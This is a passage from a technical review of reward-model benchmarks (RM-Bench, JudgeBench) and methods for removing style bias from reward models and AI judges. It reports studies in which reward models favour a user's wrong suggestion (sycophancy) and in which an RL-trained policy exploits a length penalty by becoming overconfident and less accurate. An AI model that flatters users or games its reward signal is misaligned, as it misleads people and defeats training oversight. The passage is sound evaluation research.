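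The styles also differ in length much more in some domains than in others. In chat, a correct Markdown answer averages 423 tokens and a concise one 40. In code, the averages are 664 and 503. Length is not fully balanced even in the normal cells. Detailed plain-text answers in chat average 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when right, so a preference for length can reduce normal accuracy as well.

Low accuracy on the hard cells can have different causes. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 preference pairs and averaged its results over five runs. It scored 30 percent on chat and 29 percent on code in those cells. When style was equal, it scored 73 percent on chat but only 52 percent on code. In chat, the model could often detect the error but gave more weight to style. In code, it could hardly detect the bug, so style determined which response scored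 higher.

Safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers refusing or answering, a much larger difference than one changed word. When refusing is correct, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected ones, so these pairs have the flaw that RM-Bench was meant to correct. Without the safety domain, the Skywork model's average falls from 70.1 to 61.5 percent.

A preference for detail is partly legitimate on safety prompts that a model should answer, because a full answer usually contains more detail than a refusal. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the training data to reduce style bias, easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96 to 52 percent.

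The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent. The paper's text gives 183 chat prompts, but its dataset summary gives 129, which is also the number that Wang and colleagues and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) count in the version they used. The published chat scores fit 183. The Skywork model's hard accuracy of 33.88 percent is 186 correct out of 549 comparisons (three for each of 183 prompts), and no whole number of correct answers out of 387 (three for each of 129) gives that percentage. The original chat results therefore seem to come from a larger set than the one in use now. The paper also reports starting with 447 math problems and keeping 529, which is impossible if each problem supplied one pair.

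Scores from separate papers are harder to compare when the papers average them differently. The official method weights the four domains equally, while averaging over all prompts would give math a weight of 40 percent. InternLM2-20B, which is unusually good at the hard math pairs, scored 50.7 percent on the hard cells in the original paper and 62.8 percent in the evaluation by Liu, Zeng and colleagues. A different weighting could explain much of that gap.

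*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also raises the concern that training data may overlap with both RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench started with 984 code prompts and 447 math prompts, the same numbers as in RewardBench, so they are probably the same prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a later version of the Skywork training data left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on the cleaned data averaged 64.7 percent on RM-Bench, down from 70.1 percent for its predecessor. This is weak evidence that the overlap had helped, because different groups ran the two evaluations and nearly all of the drop was in the easy cells.

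RM-Bench also tests only two style features, length and Markdown. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias that the benchmark doesn't measure. They nonetheless report that RM-Bench scores correlate with the performance of trained policies better than RewardBench scores do.

### Scores in 2026

The style gap has nearly closed for the best scalar reward models, but not for most others. The highest scores come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues released in July 2025. Wang and colleagues still described the series as state of the art on RM-Bench's style biases in September 2026. The table compares the series with two scalar models from 2026 studies. Scores are in percent, and the last column is easy accuracy minus hard accuracy, in percentage points.

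| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 4.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 10.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B, 26 million pairs | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B, 26 million pairs | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, about 75,000 pairs | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 45.2 |
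| AdaJudge, Qwen3 8B, about 40,000 pairs | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 | 50.5 |

The Skywork-V2 models use the ordinary preference loss, so their advantage probably comes mainly from their data. The amount of data alone doesn't explain it, because in an earlier experiment with the same data pipeline, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve the starting model, while adding curated pairs steadily raised scores. The top model also trained on pairs that the curation process had rejected, with their labels reversed.

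The base model matters too. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, the model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 16 points higher on the hard cells than the one built on Qwen3 8B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues do not isolate the cause. The training data came from more than 40 public sources, so some of it may resemble RM-Bench. But overlap with RM-Bench alone would not explain why the top model also beat every other open reward model on six other benchmarks.

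Scalar models trained on smaller datasets remain close to the 2024 results. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five published reward models before trying to correct them and found hard accuracies from 44.6 to 60.0 percent. A Skywork-V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored highest, so training on millions of curated pairs does not remove the problem from small models.

A reward model's average accuracy can improve without its style bias shrinking. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how reward models combine information from different tokens. With Phi-3.5-mini as the base, this raised the average from 58.0 to 59.8 percent but lowered hard accuracy from 34.7 to 21.1 percent. The improvement came from the easy and normal cells.

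Generative reward models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports an average of 79.2 percent and a hard accuracy of 70.7 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning only when it is uncertain. The scalar Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B has about the same hard accuracy at a quarter of the size. An older 32-billion-parameter generative model averaged 83.9 percent in the comparison by Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

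In the most recent generative result, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, *RIGHTDIFF*, to list the differences between two responses and decide which ones matter. It averaged 76.1 percent, with 92.4 percent on safety and 63.2 percent on code. They say it beats all open-source reward models, but their comparison leaves out the Skywork-V2 series, whose 1.7-billion-parameter model had already reached 78.7 percent.

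The evidence on AI judges is older and less consistent. GPT-4o averaged 72.5 percent in the comparison by Chen, Huang and colleagues and 73.1 percent in the one by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 61.0 percent in the first and 74.5 percent in the second. The judging prompt or scoring method therefore probably has a large effect. Both judges date from 2024, and neither comparison reports their easy and hard accuracy separately, so it is unclear how much style sways current frontier models when they act as judges.

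## Removing style bias from trained reward models

Skywork-V2's developers curated millions of preference pairs, which few others can afford to do. Two studies from 2026 tried to remove style bias without collecting new pairs. Fein and colleagues edit a trained reward model's activations each time it scores a response. Wang and colleagues reweight the existing training pairs and retrain the reward model.

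### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues start with responses that differ mainly in one feature, such as length. They record the final-layer activations at the last token and take the difference between the two groups' averages, as Mass Mean Shift does in GENIES. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a unit vector v. When the reward model scores a new response with activations h, they replace h with

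h′ = h − (h·v)v

before the output layer computes the score. The dot product h·v measures how far h lies along v, so h′ has no component in that direction.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. Long answers average (5, 5) and short ones average (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The output layer adds twice the first number to the second. A long wrong answer at (4, 2) scores 10, and a short correct answer at (3, 0) scores 6. For the long answer, h·v is 4, so h′ is (1.6, −1.2) and the score falls to 2.0. For the short answer, h·v is 1.8, so h′ is (1.92, −1.44) and the score falls only to 2.4, which is now higher than the wrong answer's score.

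The projection removes everything that lies along v, whatever it represents. If correct answers also tend to lie further along v than wrong ones, the reward model loses some of its evidence about correctness.

### Which biases the projection removed

Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork-V2 reward models, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa. To measure length bias, they had Llama 3.1 8B write correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems, then expand the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. The table shows the percentage of the time each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length, before and after the projection.

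| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model had relied on length and did no better than guessing without it. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often preferred a shorter wrong solution to a long correct one. The projection reduced this bias in all four, though the change in the last row is not statistically significant. Fein and colleagues describe checking the original solutions but not the expanded versions, so mistakes introduced by the expansion may explain some of the lower scores for long solutions.

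The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points before the projection, and changed it by less than 4 points in either direction afterward. Position bias, a preference for answers at a particular place in a list of options, fell clearly in some models but hardly at all in others.

A related test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model was right. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, the projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama 3.1 8B version, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing only half of the component left the correlation unchanged. The right projection strength therefore depends on the model, and finding it requires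 labeled examples.

Sycophancy persisted in the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. They took questions that each model had judged correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion, and the models then favored the wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. On BigBench questions, the projection reduced this rate from 37 to 16 percent for the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, its agreement with the user also fell, from 57 to 17 percent. The direction that the projection removes evidently represents agreement in general, including helpful agreement.

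Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular language models' writing as resistant to removal, but the evidence for this is weaker. They trained a classifier to detect this bias in the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier, whose AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.62 (0.5 is chance). For length bias, which they class as easy to remove, the second classifier's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.77.

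### Accuracy and transfer to other data

The length projection slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Accuracy fell by the same amount when Fein and colleagues removed several biases together. No model lost more than 2.3 points. However, their formal test was lenient because it only ruled out a loss of 5 points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

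It is less clear whether the repair itself transfers. Fein and colleagues applied the length projection from GSM8K to the responses in RewardBench 2. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the four newer models, the correlation was already positive, between 0.27 and 0.47, and the projection raised it slightly. They interpret this as the intended correction of models that penalize length too much. But a positive correlation is not evidence that these models were penalizing length on this benchmark. Longer responses may be better there, so the correlation alone is not enough to tell whether the change helped.

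The direction of a length bias can also depend on the task. The smallest Skywork model penalized long solutions in the GSM8K test, but on RM-Bench it did much better when the correct response was longer or more formatted. A correction that helps on one of these tests could hurt performance on the other.

Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-64 sampling. For AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, they found a new length direction using 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others. The average size of the correlation between score and length within each set of 64 responses fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, an automatic comparison that adjusts for length favored the responses the repaired model chose. The repair therefore transferred to new prompts of the same kind, but this experiment didn't test it on a new kind of task.

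On held-out GSM8K questions, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The whole improvement came from the DeBERTa model, which gained 3.6 points. None of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points.

A simpler repair, from Huang and colleagues, estimates how reward varies with length across many prompts and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and a trend that holds across prompts can be wrong for those responses. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.12, slightly larger than with no repair. On GSM8K, accuracy fell to 61.2 percent.

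### Suppressing formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits activations more selectively. It uses sparse autoencoders to separate out individual features in the early layers, then sets to zero the ten that respond most consistently to Markdown. It identifies them using 500 pairs of responses that have the same content with and without formatting. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, but lowered it by 5.1 points on the easy ones and 1.0 point on the normal ones.

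Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting a mean-difference vector at each selected layer, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48 and 60 percent. They conclude that separating the features is necessary. This doesn't contradict the projection results, because a projection removes only as much of a direction as a response contains, whereas they subtracted the full vector even from plain responses. One Skywork model then scored 21 percent on the easy comparisons and 82 percent on the hard ones, which suggests that the subtraction had reversed its preference for formatting.

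### Measuring the influence of each training pair

Wang and colleagues look for the source of the bias in the training data. A trained reward model can be altered slightly in many ways and still fit the training data well. If the altered copies that fit a particular preference pair best also tend to do worse on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, then giving that pair more weight would favor those copies and probably worsen performance on the hard comparisons. A susceptibility measures the size and direction of this effect.

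Formally, each copy has weights w and a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), multiplied by a factor that keeps w close to the trained model. Here n is the number of training pairs, L is the average training loss, and β sets how strongly that loss matters. Let φ(w) be the loss on the hard comparisons and ⟨φ⟩ its average over the copies. Now move a small fraction h of the total training weight onto one pair, z, whose loss is ℓ_z. The susceptibility is

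χ_z(φ) = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

The derivative is a covariance because changing the weight multiplies each copy's probability by exp(−nβh(ℓ_z − L)), up to a constant. Copies that fit z unusually well become more probable, and ⟨φ⟩ changes if those copies have unusually high or low values of φ.

For example, suppose four equally probable copies have hard losses of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The first two have a loss on z 0.1 below their average training loss, and the other two have a loss on z 0.1 above theirs. The covariance is −0.01, so the susceptibility is +0.01, which means that more weight on z would raise the hard loss.

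Wang and colleagues estimated these quantities for 74,508 pairs by running gradient descent with added noise near a trained reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and saving 400 versions of the model. This took about 2,000 hours of computation on Nvidia B200 GPUs.

### Reweighting and retraining

The susceptibilities form a matrix χ with one column per training pair and one row each for the easy, normal and hard losses. Wang and colleagues chose a target, dμ = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher easy loss and lower normal and hard losses. Raising the easy loss is deliberate, because a preference for elaborate style helps on those comparisons. The weight of pair j is

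ρ_j = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)_j

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which finds the smallest overall change in the weights that should produce the target, and α sets the strength. The reward model then trains again from the original language model, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight. About 5 percent of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the size of the weight.

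The theory holds only for very small changes, but the changes here were large, with a standard deviation of 0.56 around an average weight of 0.97. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a direction with the formula and find a suitable strength by experiment.

They also tried a target with 15 losses, covering each difficulty level in five prompt categories. A simple baseline ignored susceptibilities and gave pairs less weight the longer the chosen response was relative to the rejected one. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three rows are averages over five runs. The length-only result comes from one run, in which the unmodified model scored 74.0 on RewardBench 2.

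| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.6 |

With the three-loss target, the gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 45 to 17 points. Normal accuracy hardly changed, so the reward model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. The length-only weights overcorrected, making the model strongly prefer short, plain responses. Wang and colleagues didn't tune the strength of this baseline, so a milder version might have done better.

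The improvement also varied by domain. In chat, easy and hard accuracy both ended at about 66 percent, so the average style advantage disappeared. In code, easy accuracy stayed at about 73 percent and hard accuracy at about 29 percent, so the style bias was almost unchanged.

Wang and colleagues used the weights to investigate the main side effect, the collapse in easy accuracy on alarming but harmless prompts. They found 2,112 training pairs, with an average weight of only 0.27, in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal and was more than twice as long. Resetting these pairs' weights to 1 and retraining reduced the 44-point drop to 13 points and left the gain on hard comparisons intact.

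These weights worked on related models without new susceptibilities. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. Evidence of transfer to other test data is weaker because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and strength.

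### What each repair requires

To use projection, a developer has to name the bias and produce examples that differ in it. A few hundred examples can be enough, and the method doesn't need retraining or the original training data, so it is practical for a reward model that someone else trained.

Reweighting requires the preference data, enough compute to retrain, and a benchmark on which the bias affects the loss. The developer doesn't have to describe the bias as a feature of the text, but RM-Bench's designers had already done much of that work by identifying length and Markdown and building comparisons that isolate them. For a bias such as sycophancy, someone would still have to collect examples in which agreement and correctness conflict.

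### When one repair creates another bias

Removing one bias can make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest fix for length bias, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning against a Skywork-V2 reward model, using no penalty, a moderate one or a strong one.

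Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up tokens and reward models already tend to score them low.

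Lamparth and colleagues prove that accuracy on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out such an outcome. In a simplified version of their example, a reward model adds together length, confidence and correctness, each with a standard deviation of 1, but only correctness matters. If length and correctness correlate at 0.5 in the policy's initial responses, optimization with a KL penalty of strength 1 raises average correctness by 1.5, and removing length from the reward lowers that gain to 1. If the correlation is −0.5, removing length raises the gain from 0.5 to 1, even though the reward model and its benchmark scores are the same as in the first case.

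Wang and colleagues measured only benchmark accuracy, which limits what the reweighting results can establish. The best-of-64 tests of projection are more informative because they examine the responses that the reward model selects, but they did not check whether removing the length bias made those responses more overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, including the projection method, and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere.

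### Biases that nobody listed

Fein and colleagues and Sun and colleagues chose in advance which biases to correct. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also targets a preselected set, consisting of five style biases that include response length and the number of paragraphs. Wang and colleagues suggest that reweighting could address less clearly defined biases, but they tested it only on the biases RM-Bench was built to reveal.

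*RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closest to repairing biases that were not listed in advance. Its method searches for features that may inflate a reward model's scores, then fine-tunes the model on data that targets them. The search identified six such mechanisms, and the fine-tuning improved results on two bias benchmarks for all three reward models tested. This is evidence that fine-tuning can repair biases found by a search, but they must still be found first.

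Automatic searches can find style cues that a developer might overlook. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 without a list of biases to look for. It found the familiar length and formatting cues, and also found that math responses with a teacherly opening tended to be preferred. The study did not test a fix for any of these cues on a reward model.

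## JudgeBench: hard questions with known answers

Reducing style bias doesn't give a reward model the ability to detect errors, such as the bugs in RM-Bench's code pairs. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests that ability with questions that are hard for a strong language model but have an answer key. The labels come from the key rather than from human raters, who are unreliable on such questions.

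### How the pairs are made

The pipeline works with any set of questions that comes with an automatic way to check answers:

1. Sample several answers to each question from one strong model. For the main set, this was GPT-4o.
2. Grade the answers with the answer key or, for programs, with tests.
3. Discard the questions that the model always or never got right.
4. Pair a correct answer with an incorrect one for each remaining question.

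Tan and colleagues reasoned that if a model can't answer a question reliably, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For the knowledge category, they drew 1,400 exam questions from 14 disciplines. Across repeated attempts, GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 347 of the questions, and the researchers kept 11 of these per discipline.

| Category | Source | Pairs |
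|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, college-level questions with up to ten options | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench, including logic puzzles | 98 |
| Math | LiveBench, competition problems | 56 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, programming contest problems | 42 |

Automatic grading can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. The multiple-choice prompt told models to repeat the chosen letter five times in a row, and in one case GPT-4o picked the right option but ended its answer with "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII." A pair containing that answer would test whether a judge notices a typo. Tan and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers and dropped any on which the two methods disagreed.

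A single model generates all the answers, so a judge can't pick the correct one by recognizing which model wrote it. This removes many of the style cues that made RewardBench easy. Correct and incorrect answers also have almost the same average length, at 562 and 561 tokens respectively.

Individual pairs are less evenly matched in length. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that the two answers are within about 15 percent of each other's length in only 169 of the 350 pairs. But the correct answer is the longer one in half of the mismatched pairs, so preferring longer answers doesn't help.

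### Results in 2024 and early 2025

The table shows some of the original results, in percent. The plain prompt asks GPT-4o only for a verdict. The other AI judges use the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to answer the question itself before comparing the two responses.

| Scorer | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
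| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 40.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| Skywork reward model, Gemma 2 27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

Reasoning made the largest difference. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6 percent at low reasoning effort, 76.6 percent at medium and 80.9 percent at high.

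Tan and colleagues tested five scalar reward models, which scored between 59 and 64 percent, about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though one had only 2 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 62.3 percent, while its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 40.9 percent as a judge. Tan and colleagues took this as a sign that developers can train a weak model to judge a stronger one. But four of the five scored exactly 50 percent on coding.

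### What "near chance" means

JudgeBench's scoring rule makes it misleading to describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, as Tan and colleagues do. An AI judge sees each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Other inconsistent verdicts count as wrong.

A judge that guesses independently each time picks the correct response twice on only 25 percent of pairs. A judge that always picks the first response scores zero. With the plain prompt, Mistral 7B chose the first response in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4 percent. A scalar reward model's scores don't depend on the order, so its chance accuracy is still 50 percent.

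If c is the share of pairs on which a judge is right in both orders and f is the share on which its verdicts conflict, then, ignoring ties,

official score = c

average single-order accuracy = c + f/2

The second formula holds because a judge that gives conflicting verdicts on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders. GPT-4o's score of 50.9 percent with the plain prompt could therefore reflect very different abilities. Suppose it knows the answer to a share k of the pairs and guesses independently in each order on the rest. Then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.509, which gives k = 0.35. Its single-order accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/2, or 67 percent. The table compares independent guessing with two other ways of handling the pairs it doesn't know.

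| What the judge does when it doesn't know | Share of pairs it knows | Single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses independently in each order | 35% | 67% |
| Always picks the same position | 51% | 75% |
| Guesses once and keeps that verdict in both orders | 2% | 51% |

GPT-4o is close to chance only in the last case. Tan and colleagues report inconsistency rates for the fine-tuned judges but not for GPT-4o, so its score alone doesn't show which case is closest to the truth.

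Later data show that real judges differ in this respect. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini was right on 64.0 percent of the pairs in a single order. Most of its inconsistency came from a preference for the first position, since it chose whichever response came first on 83 pairs and whichever came second on 16. If it was about equally accurate in both orders, its official score would be about 50 percent.

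Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and probabilities without writing any text, was right in both orders on 74.0 percent of the pairs, inconsistent on 11.1 percent and wrong in both orders on 14.9 percent. If Jev had guessed independently in each order, consistent errors would have been half as common as inconsistent verdicts. Consistent errors were more common, so something in the responses must often have misled it.

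### Comparing AI judges with reward models

The scoring rule can make reward models look better than AI judges of similar accuracy. Skywork also trained an AI judge from Llama 3.1 8B, the same base as its smaller reward model. The judge officially scored 53.4 percent and the reward model 62.3 percent. But the judge gave inconsistent verdicts across the two answer orders on 18.9 percent of the pairs. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders was 62.9 percent, so the penalty for inconsistency accounts for the whole gap.

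The comparison between the Skywork reward model and its untrained base, Llama 3.1 8B, has the same problem. If Llama guessed independently in each order on the pairs it didn't know, its official score of 40.9 percent corresponds to a single-order accuracy of about 61 percent, and the reward model's lead shrinks from 21 points to less than 2. If Llama's errors were mostly consistent, the lead would remain large. The original result therefore shows that training made the verdicts more reliable across orders, but not how much it improved the ability to recognize correct answers.

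The official score penalizes inconsistent verdicts as much as consistent errors. Penalizing inconsistency is reasonable for a developer who wants a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the order of the responses, but the two kinds of failure affect training differently. If the developer randomizes the order, position bias mostly adds noise to the reward, while a consistent error rewards the same wrong answer every time.

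Comparing scores across studies also requires knowing each scorer's chance level. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a scorer based on the similarity of text embeddings got 47.5 percent on JudgeBench (confidence interval 42.6 to 51.8 percent). Because that scorer rates responses one at a time, its result is indistinguishable from guessing. The same score from an AI judge under the official rule could reflect substantial knowledge.

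### Judging compared with solving

Tan and colleagues tested whether judging is easier than solving by asking four models to answer the JudgeBench questions directly. Judging seems like it should be easier, because a judge has two candidate answers and knows that one is correct. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for solving and then for judging.

| Model | Coding | Math | All categories |
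|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 → 59.5 | 58.9 → 75.0 | 54.6 → 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 → 64.3 | 60.7 → 66.1 | 64.6 → 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.7 → 50.0 | 67.9 → 69.6 | 57.7 → 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.3 → 26.2 | 37.5 → 64.3 | 40.3 → 47.1 |

The figure given here for Llama's solving accuracy in math is corrected from the paper, which reports 63.3 percent for math and 67.9 percent for reasoning. Those percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions only if they are swapped.

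Overall, each model judged answers about as well as it solved problems, except Gemini, which judged somewhat better. All four models were better at writing a correct program than at recognizing one, but better at judging math answers than at producing them. Tan and colleagues suggest that errors in code are harder to evaluate, while logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot. The judging advantage in math was large only for GPT-4o and Gemini. Llama judged just one more problem correctly than it solved.

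The scoring rule also affects this comparison, because a solver needs one correct answer while a judge needs two consistent verdicts. This difference can't fully explain Claude's coding gap, because even if all its judging errors there were inconsistent verdicts, its single-order accuracy would be 82 percent, below the 88 percent it achieved by solving. For GPT-4o and Llama, inconsistency could account for the entire coding gap.

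Some of the overall agreement between judging and solving follows from the design. The Arena-Hard prompt makes the judge solve the problem first, so a wrong solution is likely to lead to a wrong verdict. The filter also kept only questions that GPT-4o got right some of the time but not always, which tends to put its solving accuracy near the middle.

More recent experiments separate the two abilities more cleanly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, which, like Jev, return probabilities without writing reasoning. GPT-5.6 solved each problem and wrote a short reference answer, and the decision models checked whether each response agreed with it. The least accurate of the 14, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 66.6 to 88.0 percent on JudgeBench. Eleven of the others reached at least 90 percent, close to the best reasoning judges.

 

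The reference helped that smallest model less on coding, where it was about 79 percent accurate, compared with 98 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 judging with reasoning and no reference. A judge given a short summary of a correct program still has to work out whether a different program also works. Li and colleagues found a similar limit. Jev was almost perfect on RewardBench's code pairs, where the bug is visible in the text, but it was 21 points less accurate than GPT-6 on JudgeBench's coding pairs, where a judge has to trace what the program does.

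Written reasoning can also substitute for a reference answer. When Subramanian tested Qwen3.5-4B as a judge, its accuracy was 65.6 percent without written reasoning and 84.0 percent with it, although the model judged each pair in only one order when it reasoned. The weights were the same in both cases, so the lower accuracy reflects what the model could work out in a single step rather than what it had learned. Much of the difficulty in judging questions like these is finding the answer. A reference answer does not help on problems that no available model can solve.

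### Judging one's own answers

Because GPT-4o wrote all 350 pairs, the filter selected questions on which GPT-4o in particular was unreliable. To measure the resulting bias, Tan and colleagues ran the pipeline again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, which produced 270 pairs. Claude's score fell from 64.3 percent on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8 percent on its own. GPT-4o's score fell slightly, from 56.6 to 53.9 percent, which was the highest score on Claude's pairs among the models they compared.

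Claude was the stronger model, so the questions it sometimes got wrong were probably harder in general. GPT-4o faced those harder questions but no longer had to judge its own uncertain answers, which may be why its score changed so little. Claude faced harder questions and also had to judge its own uncertain answers. A preference for its own writing can't explain the drop in Claude's score, because Claude had written both responses in every pair.

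This matters for developers who use a model to judge its own samples. In best-of-N sampling, the judge's choice affects correctness only on questions where some samples are right and others are wrong. JudgeBench's pipeline selects these questions, and a model's own judgment is likely to be least reliable on them.

### Scores in 2026

The best judges now get nearly all the pairs right. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 350 GPT-4o pairs, from studies by Subramanian, Li and colleagues, and Miao and colleagues.

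| Scorer | Accuracy | How the study handled order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | Averaged both orders |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 93.1 | Used one order |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | Averaged both orders |
| d1-ultra, decision model | 84.6 | Averaged both orders |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4 | Averaged both orders |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B, scalar | 71.1 | Order makes no difference |
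| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 70.1 | Averaged both orders |
| AdaJudge, Qwen3 8B, scalar | 66.0 | Order makes no difference |

Open-weight judges are not far behind. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.4 percent for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the GPT-4o and Claude pairs combined.

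Chance is 50 percent for every score in the table, so these results are not directly comparable with the official scores of AI judges from 2024. For the strongest judges, the two kinds of score differ little. GPT-6 changed its verdict on 0.9 percent of the pairs when Li and colleagues reversed the order, so its official score would be at least 92 percent. Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict on 29.3 percent, and its single-order accuracy averaged 69.9 percent. Together, these figures imply an official score of about 55 percent, only a few points above GPT-4o's result with the plain prompt.

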